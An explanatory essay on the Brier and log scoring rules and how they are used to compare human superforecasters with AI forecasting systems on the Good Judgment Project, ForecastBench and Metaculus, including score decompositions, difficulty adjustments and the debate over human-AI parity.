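# Brier and log scores in judging human and AI forecasters on AI questions

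## How the Brier and log scores work, and what reliability and resolution measure

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The Brier score and the log score are formulas that compute a number from such a forecast and what then happened. Both date from around 1950, and weather forecasters were the first to use them heavily. They now serve to compare people with AI systems, mostly large language models, on questions about elections, prices, wars and the progress of AI itself. The Good Judgment Project (a large forecasting study) and ForecastBench (a running comparison of language models with people) chose the Brier score, while the forecasting platform Metaculus chose the log score.

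A single forecast of 70% cannot turn out right or wrong, because it leaves a 30% chance that the event won't happen. Judging forecasters therefore requires a scoring formula and a record of many forecasts, and luck can still affect the result even when the record is fairly long. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a case where every question is a coin flip. One forecaster knows this and always says 50%, while a rival is ten percentage points off every time. The rival still has about a 16% chance of having the better average Brier score after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

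### The two formulas

For a question with a yes or no answer, the Brier score is (*q* − outcome)², where *q* is the probability the forecaster reports and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The scores are averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

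The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a forecast of *q* that an event will happen, the score is ln *q* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, with a maximum of 0 and no lower limit. A forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then happened scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they do on other questions.

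| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

The two columns differ most at the bottom. Between 1% and 0.1%, the Brier score barely changes because it is already close to its worst possible value, while the log score drops by another 2.3.

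The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that existing scoring methods tempted forecasters into "hedging", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier's original formula still causes confusion because, unlike the modern one, it adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. A yes/no question therefore counts twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", and the score runs from 0 to 2. The ten rain forecasts in Brier's example score 0.19 on the original scale and 0.095 on today's. If an older work gives constant 50% forecasts a score of 0.5, it uses the original formula, and halving its Brier scores converts them to the modern scale.

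In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the log score to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. They also credit that paper with the general idea of a score that forecasters cannot improve by reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe.

### Why an honest report scores best

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

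Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. By the forecaster's own reckoning there is a chance *p* of a Brier loss of (1 − *q*)² and a chance 1 − *p* of a loss of *q*². The expected loss is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster has no control over *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the event being uncertain. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so only reporting their actual belief gives the forecaster the best expected score. The penalty for small departures is slight, though. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 80% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.01 per question.

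For the log score, turn the sign round so that it too counts as a loss. The expected loss is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope as *q* changes is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative while *q* is below *p* and positive once *q* is above it, so the loss bottoms out exactly at *q* = *p*. A forecaster who reports something else expects to lose an extra

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

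This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *q* from *p*, a standard measure in information theory of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is the log score's penalty for error, as (*q* − *p*)² is the Brier score's. The Brier penalty for a ten-point error is 0.01 whatever the true probability, but the log penalty varies with the true probability. MacKay shows that for a small error the log penalty is roughly (*q* − *p*)² divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is twice the Brier penalty when the true probability is 50%, and about ten times the Brier penalty when it is 5%.

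Absolute error, the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, fails this test, though it may seem more natural than the Brier score. Its expected value is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which is a straight line in *q*, so unless the line is flat, its lowest point is at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a loss of 0.42 from forecasting 70% and 0.30 from forecasting 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson confirm in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a forecaster with any belief other than exactly 50% minimizes expected loss by rounding it to 0 or 1.

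Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies the same rule, reversed so that higher is better, to the chance of rolling a six. The score is the probability given to the correct answer. A forecaster who honestly reports 17% averages 0.72 points, while one who reports 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecaster does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

These proofs assume that forecasters want the best average score, but a prize can change what they want. MacKay points out that if only the winner gets paid, players in second or third place near the end of a tournament do better to gamble on forecasts bolder than their actual beliefs. Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, and Merkle and Steyvers found in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that two of them, the Brier and log scores, can rank the same forecasters quite differently.

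### Splitting a score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An average score gives no hint of what a forecaster is good at. One person may know which events are likelier than others but overstate everything, while another states sober probabilities that barely differ from one question to the next. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to pull these apart in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated, so that all the 20% forecasts go together, and count how often the event happened in each group. Then

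Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

**Reliability** is the squared gap between the probability stated in a group of forecasts and how often the events in that group happened, averaged over all forecasts. Many people call this property calibration. The name "reliability" can mislead because a lower number is better. A forecaster whose events happen as often as predicted at every probability, such as 20% of the time for 20% forecasts, has a reliability of 0.

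**Resolution** is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, averaged in the same way. The base rate is the share of all questions on which the event happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Higher resolution is better, which is why the term has a minus sign.

**Uncertainty** is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the outcomes, so the forecaster can't change it. Its maximum is 0.25, when half the events happen.

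Suppose a forecaster has answered 100 questions. They gave 50 of the events a 20% chance, and 5 of those happened. They gave the other 50 an 80% chance, and 35 happened. The observed frequencies were therefore 10% and 70%, and the base rate was 40%.

- Reliability: the forecaster was ten points too high in both groups, and 0.1² = 0.01.
- Resolution: the frequencies of 10% and 70% each lie thirty points from the base rate of 40%, and 0.3² = 0.09.
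- Uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, the same figure that comes from averaging the hundred squared gaps directly.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives what is probably the easiest explanation of why this works. It compares the scores of three sets of forecasts on the same questions: the forecaster's original forecasts, the same forecasts with each probability replaced by the frequency observed in its group, and a constant forecast of the base rate.

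| Forecasts | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| As issued (20% and 80%) | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| Corrected (10% and 70%) | 0.150 | −0.468 |
| Base rate every time (40%) | 0.240 | −0.673 |

Reliability is how much correcting the probabilities would lower the forecaster's score (0.160 − 0.150 = 0.01). Resolution is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than the base rate (0.240 − 0.150 = 0.09). Uncertainty is the score of the base rate (0.240).

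The log column splits in the same way, because the argument doesn't depend on squares. As a loss, the forecaster's average log score is 0.500, which is a reliability of 0.032, minus a resolution of 0.205, plus an uncertainty of 0.673. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score divides into these three terms, using a measure of distance that depends on the score. For the log score, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the uncertainty term is Shannon entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability in information theory. The split is therefore no reason to prefer the Brier score, except perhaps that its terms are easier to work out by hand and to read off a chart. The two scores do weigh errors differently. In the example, saying 20% when the truth was 10% adds 0.037 per question to the log loss,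 and saying 80% when the truth was 70% adds 0.028, while each error adds 0.01 to the Brier score.

Brier's 1950 paper contains a real example of poor reliability. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained on only half of the occasions to which the forecaster had given a chance of 80% or more. Rain did come more often after the higher forecasts, but the probabilities were far too high. This kind of error is easy to fix because anyone with the record can lower the stated probabilities. Poor resolution is harder to fix because the forecaster has to learn something new about the events.

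A forecaster can have good reliability without knowing anything about the individual events. One who says 40% on each of the hundred questions above is perfectly reliable, because 40% of the events happen. But their resolution is zero and their Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the 0.16 of a forecaster who was ten points off on every question. Claims that a forecaster, human or AI, is "well calibrated" therefore need to come with a figure for resolution or for the overall score. A low Brier score does not imply good calibration either. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists the belief that it does among the common mistakes in medical research.

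Murphy's groups work well when forecasters give round values such as 20% or 80%, but are harder to use when forecasts span the whole scale. If a model forecasts 63.7% only once, that forecast forms a group of one, whose frequency can only be 0% or 100%. If every forecast were unique, replacing each with its group's frequency would produce a perfect record, so the calculation would show maximum resolution and terrible reliability regardless of the forecaster's skill. Analysts therefore sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and their choice of bins affects the results.

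In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed how the number of bins affects reliability and resolution, using 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. Reliability and resolution were both zero with a single bin, and both grew as the number of bins increased. With few bins, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score of 0.19, because the sum leaves out differences between forecasts in the same bin. Two more terms are needed to account for those differences. Small samples also introduce bias. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a decomposition computed from a finite record overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve. Comparing two forecasters' reliability and resolution tells us little unless the analyst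 used the same bins for both and had plenty of forecasts in each.

### Why raw scores depend on the questions

Every score includes uncertainty, which depends on the questions. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each event cannot reach a Brier score of 0 unless all those probabilities are 0 or 1. Such a forecaster expects to score 0.09 on events with a true chance of 10% and 0.16 on events with a true chance of 20%. Hoessly compares that difference of 0.07 with the 0.01 that a ten-point error adds to the expected score. A modest change in the questions can therefore affect scores much more than a substantial difference in skill.

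Hoessly's simulations show the same thing across whole sets of cases. In one, modelled on a medical problem where most outcomes were fairly predictable, forecasts that were all ten points too high had a median Brier score of 0.064. In another, with less predictable outcomes, perfect forecasts scored 0.168. A ranking by raw score would put the biased forecaster far ahead of the perfect one.

AI forecasters' Brier scores also need to be compared with the uncertainty term. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using a different scoring rule as the reward for each copy, and tested them on 965 questions. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186 and the best trained copy 0.165. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so the uncertainty term was 0.204. A forecaster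 could have got that score without hindsight by answering 27.0%, the base rate in the training questions, every time. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018 and the best copy by 0.039. Those gains are real, but much smaller than their gains over the 0.25 scored by always saying 50%.

One common remedy is a skill score, which divides the forecaster's score by that of a baseline, such as the base rate, and subtracts the result from one. It shows how much the forecaster improves on the baseline, but it does not make different sets of questions comparable, because the same error counts for more when the baseline score is smaller. An error that adds 0.01 to the Brier score is 4% of a baseline score of 0.25 but 11% of a baseline score of 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are in general not proper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number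 of questions grows. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events and different base rates.

The remaining option is to compare forecasters on exactly the same questions. This is difficult to arrange because in most tournaments people choose which questions to answer. A forecaster who picks only nearly settled questions, with true chances around 2% or 98%, can expect a Brier score of about 0.02 just by forecasting those chances, while 0.20 may be a good score for a better forecaster who answers more uncertain questions.

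## The case for the Brier score: the Good Judgment Project and ForecastBench

People who favor the Brier score usually first point out that it is bounded. A forecaster can lose at most 1 point on a question, so in a set of 200 questions, a single forecast that is certain and wrong adds at most 0.005 to the average. The same forecast sends an average log score to minus infinity. A Brier ranking therefore depends on how forecasters did across the whole set rather than on one terrible miss.

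The Brier score is also a mean squared error, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds note in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, so the usual statistical tools for squared errors apply to it. For example, when forecasts are pooled by averaging, the pooled forecast's score equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. If two people forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The variance of their forecasts is 0.01, so their pooled forecast of 70% scores 0.09.

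Defenders also cite the score's long record, from weather forecasting to the two projects below. That record is of limited use for comparing raw scores, which depend on the questions asked, but it includes large controlled experiments.

The most formal defense is the economist Reinhard Selten's *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998). It proves that only the quadratic rule, which for yes/no questions is the Brier score, meets four conditions. The rule must reward honest reports, treat all possible answers alike, and give the same score when someone adds an answer with zero probability to the list. The fourth condition, neutrality, is that when one of two rival forecasts is true, the expected penalty for holding the other doesn't depend on which one is true.

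The log score fails this last test. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%. If 10% is right, the first forecaster's expected log loss per question is 0.144 higher than the second's. If 1% is right, the second's is 0.071 higher than the first's. The difference in expected Brier loss is 0.0081 in both cases. Selten also objected to the log score's extreme sensitivity near zero. A theory that gives 0% to an event with a true chance of one in a million has an infinite expected log loss, however good the theory is otherwise.

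Selten's argument depends on neutrality being desirable. An insurer who prices a 10% risk at 1% may go bankrupt, while one who prices a 1% risk at 10% only loses customers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes the related criticism that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate. Selten's argument is strongest where both kinds of error do about equal harm and the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters little.

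### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed at first, and the Good Judgment Project won. Its leaders, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away, and the organizers tried to choose ones where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This range suited the Brier score because it left few occasions for extreme forecasts, where the Brier and log scores differ most.

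Forecasters could update their forecasts as often as they liked while a question was open, and each forecast stood until they replaced it. The project scored the standing forecast every day, averaged over the days, and then averaged over the questions. Suppose a forecaster says 60% for the first 40 days and 90% for the next 60, and the event happens. On a 0–1 scale, the score is 0.16 on each of the first 40 days and 0.01 on each of the next 60, for an average of 0.07 over the 100 days. The project used Brier's original 0–2 scale, which doubles this to 0.14. A forecaster who skipped a question received the median score of the group members who had answered it, so skipping hard questions brought no automatic advantage.

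Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested three ways to improve these scores over the first two years. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training course in probability, and some to teams that shared information and argued about their reasons. They also put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, the first "superforecasters", into elite teams.

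All three helped. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that in the first year teams were 23% more accurate than individuals, and the first superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else. On today's scale those scores are 0.125 and 0.185.

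The gap between 0.125 and 0.185 overstates the difference in skill, because the project chose the superforecasters for their scores that year, and some of them must have been lucky. Their later forecasts are better evidence, because luck should have faded. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that they stayed highly accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions, so the Brier ranking had evidently picked out a lasting ability. It is harder to determine how much of their later success came from talent and how much from working in elite teams, because nobody assigned people to those teams at random. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small elite crowds beat larger ordinary ones in both prediction markets and polls, so the advantage does not depend on one way of collecting forecasts.

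Mellers, Ungar and colleagues also split the scores into reliability (how accurate the stated probabilities were) and resolution (how well forecasters could tell which events would happen), and found that training, teaming and elite teams improved both. The exact size of each effect deserves some caution. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the usual decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, but fit poorly when topics vary and people keep updating their forecasts.

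The decomposition also doesn't show why a score improved. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a model for this in *Bias, Information, Noise*. It assumes that each forecaster receives an imperfect signal about an event and turns it into a probability. Bias is a consistent tendency towards yes or no. Information is the part of the signal's variation that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the rest. A researcher can fit the model to two groups of forecasters and estimate how much bias, information and noise each contribute to the difference in their Brier scores.

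Noise worsens both of Murphy's terms. Someone whose forecasts vary at random will sometimes give 90% to events that are 70% likely, which hurts reliability, and will put likely and unlikely events in the same group, which hurts resolution. When Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the tournament, they found that noise reduction consistently contributed to the gains from training, teaming and selection. The result for training was a surprise, because the project had designed it largely to correct biases.

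AI developers can easily reduce noise by running a system several times and averaging the answers. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy found that a forecasting system's scores improved as the number of runs grew.

### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, runs ForecastBench. Every two weeks, FRI releases 500 yes/no questions for AI systems. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. One asked whether the number of riots in the Philippines would exceed its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The two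 halves count equally.

Superforecasters have answered only one set of these questions, in July 2024, while new AI systems answer new questions all the time. This makes raw Brier scores nearly useless for comparing them: Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. FRI therefore adjusts the scores:

1. Compute the ordinary Brier score of each forecast.
2. Subtract the difficulty of the question. For a market question, this is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day the forecasts were due. For a dataset question, FRI estimates it with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question.
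3. Average the results, separately for dataset and market questions.
4. Add back the average difficulty of all questions, so that the result looks like a normal Brier score.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructed the market half of this calculation from FRI's public code. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had settled by August 2026, the superforecasters' raw score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Adding back the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596.

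Dataset questions have no market price to serve as a common reference, so superforecasters and newer models have to be compared through other models. If superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.03 on later questions, the method rates the superforecasters and the new model as equal. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common and that comparing them is an extrapolation. The comparison would also be misleading if the old model got worse as its knowledge aged, so FRI stops using a model to estimate question difficulty a year after its training data ends.

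FRI tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.81 for a Peer score (a comparison with other forecasters on the same question) and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is good evidence for adjusting scores, but it has little bearing on the choice between Brier and log scores.

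### The Brier Index

In March 2026 FRI began to report its results on a new scale, the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A forecaster with perfect foresight gets 100%, one who always says 50% gets 50%, and one who is always certain and wrong gets 0%. Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index because few people can interpret a score of 0.086 "squared probability units". The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but gets an index of 51%.

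Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks averages in the same order as the Brier score. They withdrew the claim on March 5, after two readers objected. For a single question, the square root turns the squared error back into the absolute error, which is not proper and gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. That incentive shrinks quickly as questions accumulate, and with ten independent questions the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one. The leaderboard's order did not change, because FRI takes the square root only after averaging.

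On the new scale, FRI's linear projection has AI matching superforecasters in May 2027 instead of March 2027, because a trend that is straight in Brier points is curved in index points.

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original contest, which gave 200 questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters and scored each group's median forecast. The public's Brier score was 0.121, about the same as the best AI model's, and the superforecasters did much better than both. Without access to market prices, the best model did worse, scoring 0.136.

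| FRI's results | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 round (raw scores) | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025 (adjusted) | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| Early 2026 (adjusted) | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi and Grok 4.20, tied) |

The superforecasters' score changes from row to row although their forecasts do not. FRI changed its method after the first row, and adjusted scores also change as more questions settle. Dominus shows that between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, entirely because the average difficulty that FRI adds back had risen by 37%. Ratios of adjusted scores are therefore unreliable. In April, Good Judgment calculated in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty,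 the same forecasts would make it 33% larger.

Both systems in the last row combine several forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI averaged eight answers from Grok with web search. The startup Cassi had several models search for news and forecast separately, then had another model weigh their reasoning.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's latest system was level with the superforecasters overall and, for the first time, slightly ahead on market questions. The one-sided p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. In preliminary results,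 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that there isn't enough data to separate them. Half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from those 57 market questions. By Dominus's figures, Cassi leads on them by about 0.005 Brier points, while the 95% confidence interval around each score is about 0.035 wide. FRI concludes only that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Even so, parity arrived earlier than FRI's central projections, which ranged from November 2026 to May 2027.

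### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' services, replied within days with *Not So Fast*. *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared improving AI systems with a "frozen" human baseline from a single exercise in 2024, and that superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts.

FRI acknowledges the first point, that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time. The complaint about teamwork is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss each other's forecasts halfway through the nine-day exercise. But there were only about eight forecasts per question, and nobody could update after the exercise ended. Since the Good Judgment Project found large benefits from teams, the 2024 figures probably understate what superforecasters can do.

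A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite objection, that the institute had compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. The criticism was fair for GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi, which is itself a kind of crowd.

Testing AI on the superforecasters' own 2024 questions would avoid the extrapolation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this and reported a system indistinguishable from superforecasters. But those questions had already settled, so a search engine might have leaked the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a result of this kind, 0.108 against 0.111, but does not treat such figures as conclusive without live tournaments.

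FRI planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would replace the old baseline. No results appear to be out as of early December, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July finding in late November. Good Judgment had also cited Metaculus's human forecasters as beating AI "by a large margin", but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead is no longer statistically significant.

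### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, so a system can get a good Brier score by repeating that price, as FRI itself discovered. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment argues that nobody has shown whether the top systems do more than repeat the price.

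Dominus calculated that copying the market price would give a forecaster a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so copying alone can't explain either score. But it does explain much of weaker systems' scores. FRI's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than if they had submitted the price unchanged.

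Beating the market is a harder test than matching the superforecasters, who also saw the prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, which was ten days more recent than the price in their prompts. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is appropriate for those two because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable, but those people chose them for doing well on much the same data.

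Murphy found a similar pattern on questions from late 2025. Of four AI systems, only Murphy's own significantly beat a simple baseline of market prices and base rates. Its gain came mainly from dataset questions, and its advantage over the market price on market questions could have been luck.

Cassi uses market prices. When its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews it, and Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01. A human forecaster would do the same, and there is nothing wrong with it for someone who just wants a good probability. But the use of prices matters for questions that have no market, because Cassi can't make this comparison there.

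Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and relied on market prices in its reasoning. Good Judgment says superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 decision, they stayed at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s. The test covers only a small number of decisions, and under the Brier score a correct forecast of 100% scores only 0.0064 better than one of 92%. Under the log score the difference would have been 0.083, but the superforecasters would have scored minus infinity if the Fed had not cut.

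## The case for the log score: Metaculus and rare events

The log score's harsh penalty for confident mistakes is also the main reason people choose it. When Metaculus revised its scoring system in late 2023, it kept the log score because that score is more sensitive than the Brier score to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. This sensitivity matters to Metaculus because one of its main goals is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences.

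Critics of the Brier score often use the example of two forecasters who gave chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 to an event that then happened. Their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.99998, so the second forecaster does worse by only 0.002. Their log scores are −6.9 and −11.5. Someone who trusted the second forecaster would have bet against the event at odds a hundred times longer, and the critics think a score should reflect that difference.

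### The argument from information theory

In information theory, the log score measures how much a forecaster still had to learn. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster says 50% and it rains, the news doubles the probability of rain to 100%, which counts as one bit of information. If the forecaster said 25%, the news quadruples it, which counts as two bits. The better the forecast, the less the outcome adds. (Bits come from logarithms to base 2, which changes the units but not the rankings.)

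A forecaster's total log score on a set of independent events is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes, because the probabilities of independent events multiply and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If one forecaster's total is 0.69 higher than another's, the first gave twice as much probability to that set of outcomes.

Brier totals have no such meaning, and they can depend on how someone divides the questions. In another of McCutcheon's examples, one forecaster gives rain a 50% chance in both New York and Tokyo, while a second gives it a one in three chance in New York and 80% in Tokyo. Both treat the two cities as independent, and it rains in both. If each city is a separate question, the second forecaster has the better Brier total, 0.48 against 0.50. If the two cities are combined into one question with four possible answers, the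 first does better, with 0.75 against 0.84 on Brier's original scale. Under the log score, the second forecaster wins either way, because they gave rain in both cities a 27% chance and the first gave it 25%.

Benedetti (2010) proved in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification* that only the log score meets three requirements: it is strictly proper, it adds up across forecasts, and it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. McCutcheon reaches the log score without requiring that scores add up, but that proof needs questions with at least three possible answers. On a yes/no question, the Brier score also depends only on the probability given to what happened, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no". The theoretical case for the log score on yes/no questions therefore depends on whether scores need to add up across forecasts.

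Benedetti also shows that, for a single event, the Brier score approximates the log score. For forecasts near 50%, the log loss is close to twice the Brier score plus 0.19. If a forecaster gave 60% to what happened, this formula gives 0.513 and the true log loss is 0.511. If the forecaster gave it only 1%, the formula gives 2.15 and the true log loss is 4.61. The choice between the two scores therefore matters little until forecasts get close to 0% or 100%.

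### How much the choice matters for rare events

Suppose that each event has a true chance of 1%. Forecaster A says 1% every time, and forecaster B says 0.1%. A's expected lead per question is 0.000081 under the Brier score and 0.0141 under the log score. The log lead is about 170 times larger, but log scores also vary much more from question to question, so it is more useful to compare each lead with its standard error, which measures how much luck affects the average. A's expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 1,960 questions under the Brier score and about 1,070 under the log score. The log score is clearly more efficient here, but few tournaments have even 1,000 questions about rare events.

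On a set made up only of these questions, the two rules usually give the same winner. A wins under the log score if more than about 0.39% of the events happen, and under the Brier score if more than about 0.55% do. With 100 or 300 questions, the share of events that happen can't fall between those limits, so the winner is always the same. With 200 questions, the rules give different winners if exactly one event happens, which has a 27% chance. The log score then correctly ranks A first, but the Brier score ranks B first.

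The rules differ much more when a tournament mixes rare events with uncertain ones, as most do. Suppose that one of 100 rare events happens. A then leads B by a total of 0.008 under the Brier score and 1.41 under the log score. Now add a question on which A says 50% and B says 60%, and suppose that event happens too. B gains 0.09 on A under the Brier score and 0.18 under the log score. B's Brier gain is eleven times A's lead on the 100 rare events, while under the log score A keeps most of the lead. A Brier ranking of a mixed tournament is therefore almost no guide to who is good at forecasting rare events.

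A log lead of 1.41 is still weak evidence. It means that A gave the 100 outcomes about four times as much probability as B did, and it depends entirely on the one event that happened. There was a 37% chance that none of the 100 events would happen, and B would then have led under both rules.

### Infinite penalties, limits and floors

McCutcheon answers Selten's objection to infinite penalties by arguing that they are fair, because someone who really believed in 0% would accept any number of losing bets against the event. Forecasters can also avoid them easily. Even if they give an event one chance in a trillion, the penalty is only about 40 bits if the event happens.

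McCutcheon also answers Selten's complaint about the log score's sensitivity near zero, arguing that differences between tiny probabilities hardly matter on average. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 10 billion increases their expected log loss by only about 0.0001. This is correct, but the difference can still matter in a single tournament. If the event happens, that forecaster loses 11.5 points more than one who said 1 in 100,000, which lowers their average over 100 questions by 0.115 and could easily decide the ranking.

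Metaculus avoids infinite scores by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions, so the worst possible log score is −6.9. Forecasters can still lose far more points than they can gain. On the platform's Baseline score, which rescales the log score so that a 50% forecast gets 0 points, the best possible result is +99.9 and the worst is −897. The limits also weaken the argument about rare events. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 100,000 has to report 1 in 1,000, so Metaculus can't distinguish between the critics' two forecasters either.

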